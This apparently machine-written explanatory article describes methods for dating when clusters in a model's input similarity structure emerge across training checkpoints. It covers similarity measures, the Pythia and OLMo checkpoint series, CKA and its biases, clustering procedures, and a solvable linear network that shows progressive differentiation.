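# Tracking how a model's input similarity structure emerges across training checkpoints

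## Input similarity, checkpoints and clusters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (token) of a text, the loss is high wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Training starts from random weights and can run for hundreds of thousands of steps. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Loading a checkpoint restores the network as it was at that step.

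A language model with random weights would treat "Tuesday" as more like "Friday" than like "March" only by chance, but a trained model generally does so. Comparing a series of checkpoints shows roughly when in training this similarity emerged. If the weekday names become similar long before the model can answer questions about the order of the days, the ability may build on that grouping, and the grouping is perhaps an early sign that the ability is coming. If they become similar only afterwards, either the ability first relied on something else or the measure of similarity missed what mattered. The order of the two changes doesn't establish whether one caused the other, since both may follow from a third.

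To get such dates, a researcher picks a fixed set of inputs, the probe set, and runs it through every checkpoint. At each checkpoint, the researcher computes a number for every pair of inputs, called their input similarity, and puts these numbers in a table, the similarity matrix. For example, the probe set "Tuesday", "Friday", "March", "July" has six pairs. At an early checkpoint, all six might score around 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so the four words form a single cluster. A cluster is a group of inputs more similar to one another than to the rest of the probe set. In this example the cluster is the whole probe set, but a real probe set has hundreds or thousands of inputs. At a later checkpoint, the two weekdays might still score 0.9 with each other, as might the two months, while the four mixed pairs have dropped to 0.3. This change is called a split, and the opposite, when several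 clusters become one, is called a merger.

### Four meanings of "alike"

All of this depends on where the number comes from, and researchers have at least four answers.

The first method uses activations, the values a network computes in successive layers between input and output. The activations of one layer form a vector, and two inputs count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The method takes little computation, but Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, object that the choice of layer is arbitrary, as is any way of combining layers. Comparing final outputs avoids this choice, but a network can produce the same output for different reasons.

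The second answer, proposed by Charpiat and colleagues, is to measure how far a training step that changes the output for one input also moves the output for the other. If the second output always moves with the first, the network cannot tell the inputs apart in any way that matters for learning. The measure compares the gradients of the two outputs, which describe how strongly each output reacts to a small change in each weight, and its usual form is the gradient kernel. They came to it from a practical puzzle. A network they had trained to align building maps with satellite images cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5, although the maps it learned from were misaligned. Their explanation is that each map was wrong in its own way, and that a network that treats many images as alike averages out the errors in their maps.

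A third approach perturbs the weights instead of taking a training step. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) perturb a trained network's weights many times in ways that keep its overall loss low, and record the loss on each input each time. They treat inputs whose losses rise and fall together as similar, reasoning that these inputs depend on the same parts of the network. They call how this measure relates to similarity of activations "a key open question".

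Finally, two inputs may be similar in that the network learns them at the same time. This is a property of a whole training run, so it can't be measured from a single checkpoint. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether tasks, rather than single inputs, that have similar activations are also learned at similar times. They gave language models 91 small tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form or extracting a number from a sentence. For each task, they averaged the model's activations over prompts it had answered correctly to get a single vector. They then held out one task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve over training from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This shows a link between two of the four meanings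 of similarity, but the correlation somewhat overstates its strength. Accuracy mostly rises during training, so any two curves will correlate to some degree, and correlation doesn't penalise a predicted curve that has the right shape at the wrong height.

The measures need not agree. For example, a tiny network could have two weights for each word, which serve directly as that word's two activations, and an output equal to 3 times the first activation plus 3 times the second. If "Tuesday" and "Friday" both have activations (1, 1), their cosine is 1 and the output is 6 for both. A training step that raises the output for "Tuesday" changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that output, which is 3 for each of Tuesday's own weights and 1 for each of the two shared multipliers. With a step size of 0.01, Tuesday's weights go from 1 to 1.03 and the multipliers from 3 to 3.01, so its output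 rises to about 6.20. Friday's own weights don't change, so only the multipliers raise its output, to 6.02.

So two words with identical activations are nearly independent by the second measure, because one moves only a tenth as far as the other. The cosine describes what the network does with the words now, while the training step shows how learning more about one word would affect the other. The words' histories could also differ. "Tuesday" might have reached (1, 1) at step 2,000 and "Friday" at step 50,000, and the activations at the last checkpoint would not show this. Conversely, Charpiat and colleagues prove that in a network with a single output and no shared weights (their term for weights that the architecture reuses in several places), two inputs with identical gradients also have identical activations wherever those activations affect the output.

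The practical upshot is that "these inputs became similar at step 5,000" is an incomplete statement until somebody names the measure.

### Comparing inputs and comparing checkpoints

The literature also often uses "similarity" to mean how alike two versions of a model are. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) computes the cosine between a word's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) at each checkpoint and the same word's embedding at the final checkpoint. In Pythia, a family of open language models, this cosine began to climb well after the first billion tokens of training and levelled off after 100 billion. The models' preference for correct word forms began to rise much earlier, at or before 100 million tokens, and the paper concludes that grammatical forms come before stable meanings.

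Their measure compares a word's embedding with the same word's embedding at a later checkpoint, so it can register change when the similarities between words stay the same, and miss change when they shift. Suppose "Tuesday" and "Friday" have a cosine of 0.8. If all the embeddings rotate together by 90 degrees between two checkpoints, each word has a cosine of 0 with its earlier embedding, but the cosine between the two words is still 0.8 and the similarity matrix is unchanged. If instead the two words each turn 18 degrees directly away from each other, each keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its earlier embedding, but the cosine between them falls to about 0.29. A late plateau in their measure therefore can't establish when a model grouped its words by meaning. The measure also has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint, wherever training stopped.

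One can also compare versions of a model by their weights. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) compute the squared distance between a checkpoint's weights and the final weights, and examine which training texts reduce it most. Literary texts align better with the path to the final weights early in training, and scientific and technical texts do later. These results describe the path training takes, but they don't directly show which inputs the model treats as similar at any point along it.

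### When a model counts as having an ability

The date a cluster appears is only interesting when compared with the date the model acquires a capability. A capability here means performance on a defined task, measured as accuracy or loss on that task alone. A model acquires it at the first checkpoint where its score passes a threshold fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by the date each model acquired them and found that the rankings agreed well across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. They report that this agreement holds for fixed thresholds, such as 80 per cent correct, but breaks down if "acquired" means reaching some fraction of the model's own best score on the task.

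The overall loss, which every training run records, is an average over all the training text, so it can fall smoothly while particular skills arrive abruptly, a point that Liu and colleagues take from earlier work. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1 within a few hundred steps. The average loss then falls by only 0.004, which is easy to miss in the ordinary fluctuation from batch to batch.

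Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite way, by jumping suddenly when a model has improved gradually. A model whose probability for the right answer has risen from one in a million to one in ten may still get every question wrong. When the right answer finally becomes the most likely one, the score jumps, although the model changed little at that moment. Graded measures can show the earlier progress. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compare the probability of a correct continuation with that of an incorrect one, such as "books." against "book." after "I love", and can track the difference during training. By the end, the models favour the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35. Whether a similarity change seems to come before an ability can therefore depend on whether a researcher measures the ability with accuracy or with a graded measure.

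### Public series of checkpoints

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model just to study how it learns. Most models with openly available weights are of limited use for this because their developers publish only the final model, as Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) point out in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Much of the work on how language models learn therefore relies on a few series whose developers also released intermediate checkpoints.

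For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), once on a large collection of English text and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. One step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. Within each version of the text, all models saw the same data in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs exactly which text they processed at each step. Using these checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data.

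Pythia's early checkpoints, saved at doubling steps, are useful even though there are few of them. A rise that begins at 100 million tokens, or about step 48, falls between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64, and a series whose first trained checkpoint was at step 1,000 would have missed it. After step 512 the checkpoints are further apart, and estimates that treat the model as unchanged between neighbouring checkpoints can be inaccurate. Nishida and colleagues compared such estimates with exact values in the smallest model of the suite and found a correlation of 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. The model evidently changes much more in a thousand steps early in training than late.

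In a single training run, the checkpoint at which a structure emerges could also be due to chance. Pythia models come in nine training runs with different random seeds, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) recommends for testing whether a result is robust. The seed determines random factors such as the starting weights, so if a structure emerges at the same checkpoint across seeds, the timing is more likely to reflect the model or its data.

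The other main source is OLMo, a line of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first generation, announced more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, along with the training text and its order. The spacing is less clear for the second generation. In its *OLMo* code repository, AI2 promises checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps". But Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found the series for the 7-billion-parameter model irregular, with extra checkpoints at steps such as 150 and 600 and apparent gaps at 100,000 and several later steps. For the 1-billion-parameter model, AI2 later reran the beginning of training and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. According to the model card, AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, this rerun shares only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 with the official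 series, which suggests that the official series has checkpoints only every 10,000 steps in that stretch. The rerun starts from the same weights but isn't identical to the original, because training at this scale is not exactly repeatable. Similarity structure seen at one step in the rerun may therefore emerge at a different step in the original, and comparing the two runs at the three later steps they share is a way to check how far they have diverged.

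It is also safer to compare models by tokens seen than by training steps, because the number of tokens per step differs between models. AI2's totals imply that a thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 4.2 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.4 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The third generation has three stages of base training, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, and training on 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to accustom the model to long texts. They say they released all intermediate checkpoints, but Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list first-stage steps that jump from 0 to 1,000, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and regret that they cannot observe the onset of grammatical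 learning there. According to the model card, AI2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, checkpoint names follow the stages and the step count restarts at each stage, so step 2,000 of the second stage comes after more than 1.4 million steps of the first.

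## From saved checkpoints to a dated history of clusters

Turning checkpoints into a dated history of clusters takes eight steps. A researcher fixes the probe set, chooses the checkpoints, computes a similarity matrix at each, normalises it, sorts the inputs into clusters, matches the clusters between checkpoints, dates the changes, and compares the dates with the curve of an ability over training. Nearly every step involves a choice that can shift a date, sometimes enough to reverse the order of a cluster change and the ability's improvement.

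### Building comparable matrices

The probe set must stay the same across checkpoints, since adding or dropping inputs can change the clusters even if the model hasn't changed. It also has to cover the distinctions of interest. If it contains no months, for example, nobody can see when weekdays separated from months. Fine distinctions probably need more inputs than broad ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares image models on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most versions of its similarity measure became stable at about 10,000 images, but one that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

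Checkpoints should lie closest together where the model changes fastest, which often means early in training. At each one, the researcher runs the probe set through the model and writes the activations of one layer into a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron (a single position in the layer). The cosine similarity of two rows x and y is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

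where the dot product x·y multiplies the two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adds up the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector.

Raw cosines can mislead if all the vectors share a large common part. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. This subtraction, called centring, prevents a change in the common part from looking as if all the inputs had merged. But centred vectors always average to zero, so a probe set that really forms one tight cluster no longer looks like one. To date the first split, it is safer to subtract the average of a separate, broader set of inputs, or to use raw cosines and track the common part separately.

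### Why compare inputs rather than neurons

Comparing activations directly between checkpoints can show a change even when the network distinguishes the inputs exactly as before. Suppose that neurons 12 and 40 swap roles during training. Every input's vector changes, but the similarity matrix stays the same because the dot product sums over all neurons, regardless of their order. The matrix also stays the same when all the vectors rotate together.

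The problem is worse between runs with different seeds, where hidden neurons have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of neurons in one network whose activations could be rebuilt from a group in the other. They found little agreement in most layers of the image networks they tested. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, instead compared the networks' similarity matrices, whose rows and columns stand for inputs and so match automatically. They could then identify corresponding layers in two networks, even when the networks had started from different random weights.

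Neuroscientists already had a method of this kind, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which they use to compare brain areas, individuals and species. In its simplest form, it lists the entries above the diagonal of each similarity matrix and computes the correlation between the two lists. Kornblith and colleagues' measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is closely related. If X and Y hold the centred activations of the same inputs at two checkpoints, its usual, linear form is

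$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks as if it compared neurons, but the numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two matrices of dot products between inputs. CKA is thus the cosine between two similarity matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the matrices are identical up to an overall scale. RSA and linear CKA even coincide under certain conditions if one first adjusts the RSA matrices for correlated errors, a result that *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites from earlier work.

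Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure can ignore too much. If it ignores not just rotation and overall scale but, for instance, any stretching of the activation space that a later layer could undo, it generally gives every representation the same score once a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has inputs. Layers of language models commonly have thousands of neurons, so a probe set of a few hundred words would have this problem.

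CKA between two checkpoints can stay high even when a cluster splits. Suppose that at an early checkpoint "Tuesday" and "Friday" have activations (1, 0), while "March" and "July" have (−1, 0). Later, "Tuesday" moves to (1, 1) and "Friday" to (1, −1), while the months stay where they were. The cosine between the two weekdays drops from 1 to 0, yet CKA between the checkpoints is 0.89, and RSA on the dot products gives 0.93, because the contrast between weekdays and months dominates both checkpoints' dot-product matrices.

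CKA and RSA measure similarity between checkpoints. They show how much the similarity matrix has changed but not which inputs moved apart. That makes them useful for a first survey: *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), for example, uses CKA to follow representations through training. A researcher can compute CKA for every pair of checkpoints, look for stretches where the scores change quickly, and then examine the clusters there. (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, build such a table from the weights alone, for a special kind of network.)

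### Measuring splits and mergers

*Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (Ma, 2026) describes a procedure for the clustering step. Ma clusters vectors of a network's answers rather than its activations, but the procedure works for either. For a given number of clusters, the k-means algorithm assigns each input to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats. The result depends on where the centres start, so Ma runs it from 12 random starts and keeps the tightest grouping. Ma increases the number of clusters from one to as many as eight, stopping at the first grouping whose coherence reaches 0.90. For vectors of length one, coherence is the average cosine within clusters, including each input's cosine of 1 with itself.

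Suppose two weekdays and two months all have a cosine of 0.9 with one another. As a single cluster they have a coherence of 0.925, so the recipe leaves them together. If the cosines between weekdays and months then fall to 0.3, the single cluster's coherence drops to 0.625, while separate clusters for weekdays and months would each have 0.95. The recipe now splits them into two clusters.

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 2 at one checkpoint may be cluster 5 at the next. To follow a particular group, such as the weekdays, a researcher counts how many inputs each earlier cluster shares with each later one and links the pairs with the largest overlap. The amount of splitting and merging can be computed from the same counts without deciding which cluster is which. Let T0 be the earlier cluster label of a randomly chosen input and T1 its later label. Ma measures splitting by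 the conditional entropy

$$H[T_1\mid T_0]=-\sum_{r,s}p(r,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(r,s)}{p(r)}$$

where p(r, s) is the fraction of inputs in cluster r at first and cluster s later, and p(r) is the fraction in cluster r at first. This is the number of bits of information that someone who knows an input's earlier cluster still lacks, on average, about its later one. Merging is H[T0|T1], with the roles reversed.

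If eight inputs form one cluster and later form two clusters of four, each input's earlier label leaves two equally likely later labels, so splitting is 1 bit. The later label determines the earlier one, so merging is 0. If two clusters of four become one cluster of eight, splitting is 0 and merging is 1 bit. An uneven split gives a lower value, about 0.54 bits when one input leaves the other seven.

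Both numbers are necessary because the count of clusters can stay the same while their members change. If two clusters of four exchange two members each, there are still two clusters, but splitting and merging are both 1 bit. Ma applied the measure to networks learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), where groups split as accuracy collapsed and mostly recombined as it recovered.

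### Errors that produce false dates

Saved checkpoints can only place an onset within an interval. If a statistic is below its threshold at step 1,000 and above it at step 2,000, the change happened somewhere in between. Two onsets have a known order only if their intervals don't overlap, and even then the distance between them may be unclear. In one of Ma's experiments, the saved checkpoints were close together at first, but later there were none between updates 100 and 200 or between 200 and 400. Ma first detected a change in the networks' internal organisation at update 5, a closer match between that organisation and the correct rule at update 200, and a gain in accuracy at update 400. The closer match therefore became detectable between updates 100 and 200, and the gain in accuracy between 200 and 400, so the gap between these two onsets could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 300 updates.

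Ma counted a change as detected when a 95 per cent confidence interval, computed over 25 starting networks, lay entirely on one side of zero. A noisier measure meets this criterion later even if the underlying change begins at the same time. Before concluding that one change came first, a researcher should therefore check how large a change each measure could have detected at the earlier checkpoint.

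Thresholds leave even more room for error if the researcher chooses them after seeing the curves. Suppose a score for how well two clusters are separated is 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at steps 1,000 to 5,000, and accuracy on a task is 0, 0.1, 0.55, 0.9 and 0.95 at the same steps. With a threshold of 0.3 for both, the clusters separate at step 2,000, before the ability arrives at step 3,000. With a threshold of 0.65, the ability arrives first, at step 4,000, and the clusters separate at step 5,000. Fixing the thresholds in advance prevents the researcher from choosing them to fit a preferred order, but the result may still depend on them, so it helps to repeat the analysis with nearby values. Ma did this for the coherence threshold and found more merging than splitting in 19 of 20 recoveries at each of the values 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

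The coherence threshold can itself create clusters. For the four words that all have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 yields two clusters, although no pair is more alike than any other. Fixing the number of clusters is riskier still. K-means set to two clusters returns two at every checkpoint, including step 0, so it can never show when the second one formed. A rule that allows a single cluster solves this, but an upper limit can still distort the result. Ma illustrates an event in which 32 items went from one cluster to eight, the maximum the recipe allows, so it might have found more without the limit.

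Some splits are noise from the clustering itself. An input halfway between two centres can change its label after a tiny change in its activations, or because k-means started from different centres. Running the clustering twice on the same checkpoint gives a rough estimate of this noise, since any splitting between the two results is an artefact. Ma used a stronger control, comparing the splitting during each of 24 collapses in accuracy with the splitting during an equally long stretch of the same run in which accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. There was more splitting during the collapse in all 24 cases. To check whether a result depends on the particular inputs, a researcher can also resample the probe set, as *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* does with 500 resamples for linear CKA.

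A date from one run may be a poor predictor of the date in another. Across 24 of Ma's runs, which differed only in their seeds, accuracy on unseen inputs first passed 80 per cent anywhere from epoch 51 to epoch 168, with a median of 94. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) When dates vary this much, the order of two events within each run is more informative than either date. Averaging the curves across runs first can hide what happens in each run. One of Ma's measures rose and then fell in every run. The individual peaks averaged 4.72, but the averaged curve reached only 2.97 because the runs peaked at different points, even after Ma had rescaled time so that all runs passed the 80 per cent mark together.

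Finally, a cluster in a trained model may not come from training. Two nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations even in a network with random weights. A researcher whose first checkpoint is step 1,000 may wrongly attribute that similarity to the first thousand steps. Including the step-0 checkpoint shows how much of the structure comes from the inputs and the architecture.

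### How far to trust CKA

An untrained baseline is especially important for CKA, because unrelated activations don't necessarily score near zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard version tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated data as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. This happens because every input is far more similar to itself than to a random other input, so the two similarity matrices agree on the diagonal whatever the rest looks like. For independent random activations of equal variance, with p neurons and n inputs, CKA is roughly p/(p + n). With 1,000 neurons, that is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. A debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1, corrects this, and any study with a small probe set should use it.

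The bias may also affect large models. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares how the language model DeepSeek-V3 represents English sentences and their Italian translations. The representations are most alike in the middle layers, according to CKA and two other measures. But when the researchers joined the activations of the last 20 tokens into one long vector, CKA, unlike the other two measures, was also very high in the first layers. The bias is one plausible explanation, because joining the tokens multiplies the number of features by 20.

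A more serious weakness for dating clusters is that CKA can stay high while fine structure changes. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which points form two clusters and a shuffle exchanges the positions of several points inside one of them. As the clusters move further apart, CKA between the original and shuffled points approaches 1, although the shuffled points have different neighbours. The same thing happened on a small scale with "Tuesday" and "Friday". If a model first separates broad categories and then finer ones, CKA over the whole probe set will show the broad split much more clearly than the finer ones. Computing CKA separately for the inputs of one broad category makes the later splits easier to find.

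CKA can also drop when little has changed. Soares and colleagues took 10,000 activation vectors from an image model and moved 2 per cent of them progressively further away. CKA between the original and altered sets eventually fell almost to zero, although the other 98 per cent of the vectors were unchanged. This can happen without outliers too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can fail a test based on CKA even when they rank all distances between inputs identically, and so agree on every input's nearest neighbours. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero. A sudden drop in CKA is therefore a reason to look at the clusters, but it isn't enough by itself to date a split.

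Soares and colleagues propose comparing representations only by the order of the distances between inputs. Their triplet index is the share of cases in which two representations agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. It is about 0.5 for unrelated representations, whatever the number of inputs or neurons, and moving 2 per cent of the inputs can lower it by at most about 6 percentage points. They tested it on checkpoints of an image model. When they compared each checkpoint with the final one from the same run, the index rose from about 0.5 to 1, which it had to reach because the last comparison was of the final checkpoint with itself. When they used the final checkpoint of a run with another seed instead, the index also rose but stayed below 1. This second result is more informative because the two runs did not have to become similar.

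The triplet index can also miss the tightening of a cluster. For example, two pairs of points might lie far from each other, with the points in one pair a distance of 1 apart and those in the other a distance of 2 apart. If the second pair closes to a distance of 1, each point still has the same nearest neighbours in the same order, so the index stays at 1. A related index that compares the distances within separate pairs falls to one third in this example.

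These are mostly constructed cases. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tested CKA on trained recurrent networks, which read an input step by step and carry their activations forward. The main task was to watch two noisy signals, wait, and then choose the weaker one. Some networks were first trained on all the simpler tasks that make up this one, some were trained on only part of them, and some stayed untrained. Earlier research on such networks suggested that a good measure should find the fully pretrained networks most similar to networks trained freely on the main task, and the untrained ones least similar.

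Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how activations move from one time step to the next, clearly separated the fully pretrained networks from the untrained ones and put the groups in the expected order. CKA did not separate them (p = 0.92), and neither did Procrustes (p = 0.71), which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Networks that were more dissimilar under DSA also tended to differ more in accuracy, though this relationship explained only about an eighth of the variation. For CKA and Procrustes, the relationship was even weaker, and greater dissimilarity went with a smaller accuracy gap.

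DSA's advantage did not hold in the same experiment with Mamba, a newer architecture that also processes sequences step by step. CKA and Procrustes separated pretrained from untrained networks with very high statistical confidence, but DSA did not (p = 0.75). Guilhot and colleagues take the DSA result as a sign that Mamba learns these simple tasks without much change to its internal dynamics, but DSA may have missed a change that the other two measures detected. The team had also tuned DSA's settings on simulated data, whereas CKA and Procrustes have no settings to tune. They say they don't know why those two measures did worse on the recurrent networks.

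Which measure works seems to depend on the architecture, so a flat curve is weak evidence that nothing changed. Before dating any clusters, a researcher can at least check whether the chosen measure distinguishes the final checkpoint from step 0.

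## A linear network learning a hierarchy of categories

For one very simple kind of network, a formula gives the similarity matrix at every moment of training, so researchers don't need to save checkpoints and can't miss an onset that falls between two of them. The network has no practical use, but it shows why clusters split in a particular order. It came from research on how children learn concepts.

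### From infants to a formula

During their first year, infants start to treat things of the same kind as alike even when they share few visible attributes. Rogers and McClelland note in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* that infants do this first for broad categories and only later for finer ones. The cognitive scientist Quillian had earlier proposed that people store such knowledge in a tree. As McClelland and Rogers describe in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, facts true of all animals are stored at "animal", so someone who finds nothing about breathing at "canary" moves up the tree until they find it. Quillian's theory alone doesn't explain why the broad categories at the top of the tree should form first.

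Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, instead used neural networks with no tree built in. One learned to predict the properties of animals and plants. Its activations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Researchers call this order progressive differentiation.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the order by simplifying the network until its equations can be solved. It builds on a solution first published in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). Each input x identifies one item, such as a canary, and the correct output lists the item's properties, such as "can fly". A first table of weights, W1, turns the input into hidden activations, h = W1x, and a second turns those into predicted properties,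 W2h. The network is linear because it applies no other operation between these steps. A single table, W2W1, would give the same outputs, but using two layers changes how the network learns.

The solution rests on several assumptions. Training minimises the squared error in steps so small that the network sees every item many times before its weights change much. The inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. The initial weights are small and about equally strong in both layers, and they hardly mix the patterns described next.

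Under these assumptions, learning depends only on a table of how strongly each property goes with each item, the input-output correlation. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over items, v, with a pattern over properties, u, and has a strength s. One mode might have positive values for animals and negative ones for plants, paired with a positive value for "can move" and a negative one for "has roots". In the network, each mode grows separately from a small initial size a₀ to its full strength s:

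$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T}-1+s/a_0}$$

Time t is in epochs, and the time constant T is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of items.

The mode sizes also determine the similarities between items' hidden activations. Apart from a rotation, an item's hidden activation along a mode is √a(t) times its value in v. If A(t) is the diagonal matrix of all the mode sizes and the columns of V are the item patterns, the dot products between items' hidden activations form the matrix V A(t) Vᵀ. The rotation differs from run to run but cancels out in the dot products. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights and found that the neurons differed but the similarity matrices were nearly identical.

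### Four items

Suppose the items are dog, cat, oak and rose. All four have 12 properties in common, the two animals share 6 more, the two plants share 6 others, and each item has 4 of its own. Each item then has 22 properties. It shares 18 of them with the other item in its category and 12 with each item in the other category. Each item's input is a vector with a 2 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, which satisfies the assumption about inputs.

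In such a tree, the square of a distinction's strength is an item's total overlap with its own group, including itself, minus its total overlap with the opposite group, divided here by the number of items. For animals against plants, that is (22 + 18 − 12 − 12)/4 = 4, so the strength is 2. For dog against cat, and likewise oak against rose, it is (22 − 18)/4 = 1, so the strength is 1. Another mode, which captures what all four items share, has strength 4. Broad distinctions are stronger because more items and more properties contribute to them.

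With a₀ = 0.001, the common mode reaches half its final size at about 1.04T, animals against plants at 1.90T, and dog against cat at 3.45T. With a learning rate of 0.001, T is 250 epochs, so these dates are epochs 259, 475 and 863. The cosine similarities before, between and after the two splits are as follows, with rows and columns in the order dog, cat, oak, rose:

$$
\underset{t=T}{\begin{pmatrix}1&0.98&0.93&0.93\\0.98&1&0.93&0.93\\0.93&0.93&1&0.98\\0.93&0.93&0.98&1\end{pmatrix}}
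\quad
\underset{t=2.5T}{\begin{pmatrix}1&0.92&0.36&0.36\\0.92&1&0.36&0.36\\0.36&0.36&1&0.92\\0.36&0.36&0.92&1\end{pmatrix}}
\quad
\underset{t=6T}{\begin{pmatrix}1&0.50&0.25&0.25\\0.50&1&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25&1&0.50\\0.25&0.25&0.50&1\end{pmatrix}}
$$

The network has learned the single cluster at time T. At the start, all modes have the same tiny size, so the cosine between any two of the four hidden vectors is 0. Training first merges the items, as the network learns what they have in common, and then splits them. Centring the four vectors would hide this merger.

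The cosine between animals and plants also keeps falling during the second split, from 0.36 to 0.25, but their dot product barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.50 for inputs of length one. The cosine falls mainly because the vectors grow longer as each item acquires a direction of its own, so the drop is not evidence that the network was still learning to tell animals from plants.

### One change, three dates

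In this network, the ability to predict an item's properties develops together with these similarity clusters. A mode's size a(t) determines both how far its items have separated in the hidden layer and how much of its final contribution to the outputs the network has learned.

Different measures would still give different dates. The squared error from confusing animals with plants is proportional to (s − a)² and halves at 1.68T. The mode's contribution to the hidden dot products is proportional to a and reaches half its final value at 1.90T. Its contribution to the output dot products is proportional to a², since Saxe and colleagues show that the output similarity matrix is the square of the hidden one. This contribution reaches half its final value at 2.12T. With the same 50 per cent threshold, the error seems to fall first, the hidden layer to reorganise next and the outputs to follow,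 although only one quantity, a, has changed. Small gaps between such dates in larger networks may have the same cause.

### Why the splits are abrupt

The data stay the same throughout, yet long periods of little change alternate with quick transitions. The reason is that a mode's growth is proportional to its current size:

$$T\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

A training step changes each layer's weights in proportion to the other layer's weights, so the steps are tiny while both are near zero. As one layer strengthens, it speeds up the other, until the mode approaches full strength and the remaining error vanishes.

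In the example, the dog–cat mode takes 2.35T to reach a tenth of its final size and another 2.20T to reach nine tenths. If a₀ were a millionth instead of a thousandth, the mode would take 5.81T to reach a tenth, but still only another 2.20T to reach nine tenths. Smaller initial weights therefore make the split look more sudden relative to the whole run.

Saxe and colleagues compare this with a network that has a single layer of weights. In that network, a mode that starts from zero grows as s(1 − e^(−t/T)), so every mode reaches half its final size at 0.69T, whatever its strength. The network eventually learns the same associations, but it doesn't learn them in stages, and it learns broad and fine distinctions at nearly the same time.

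### Temporary errors

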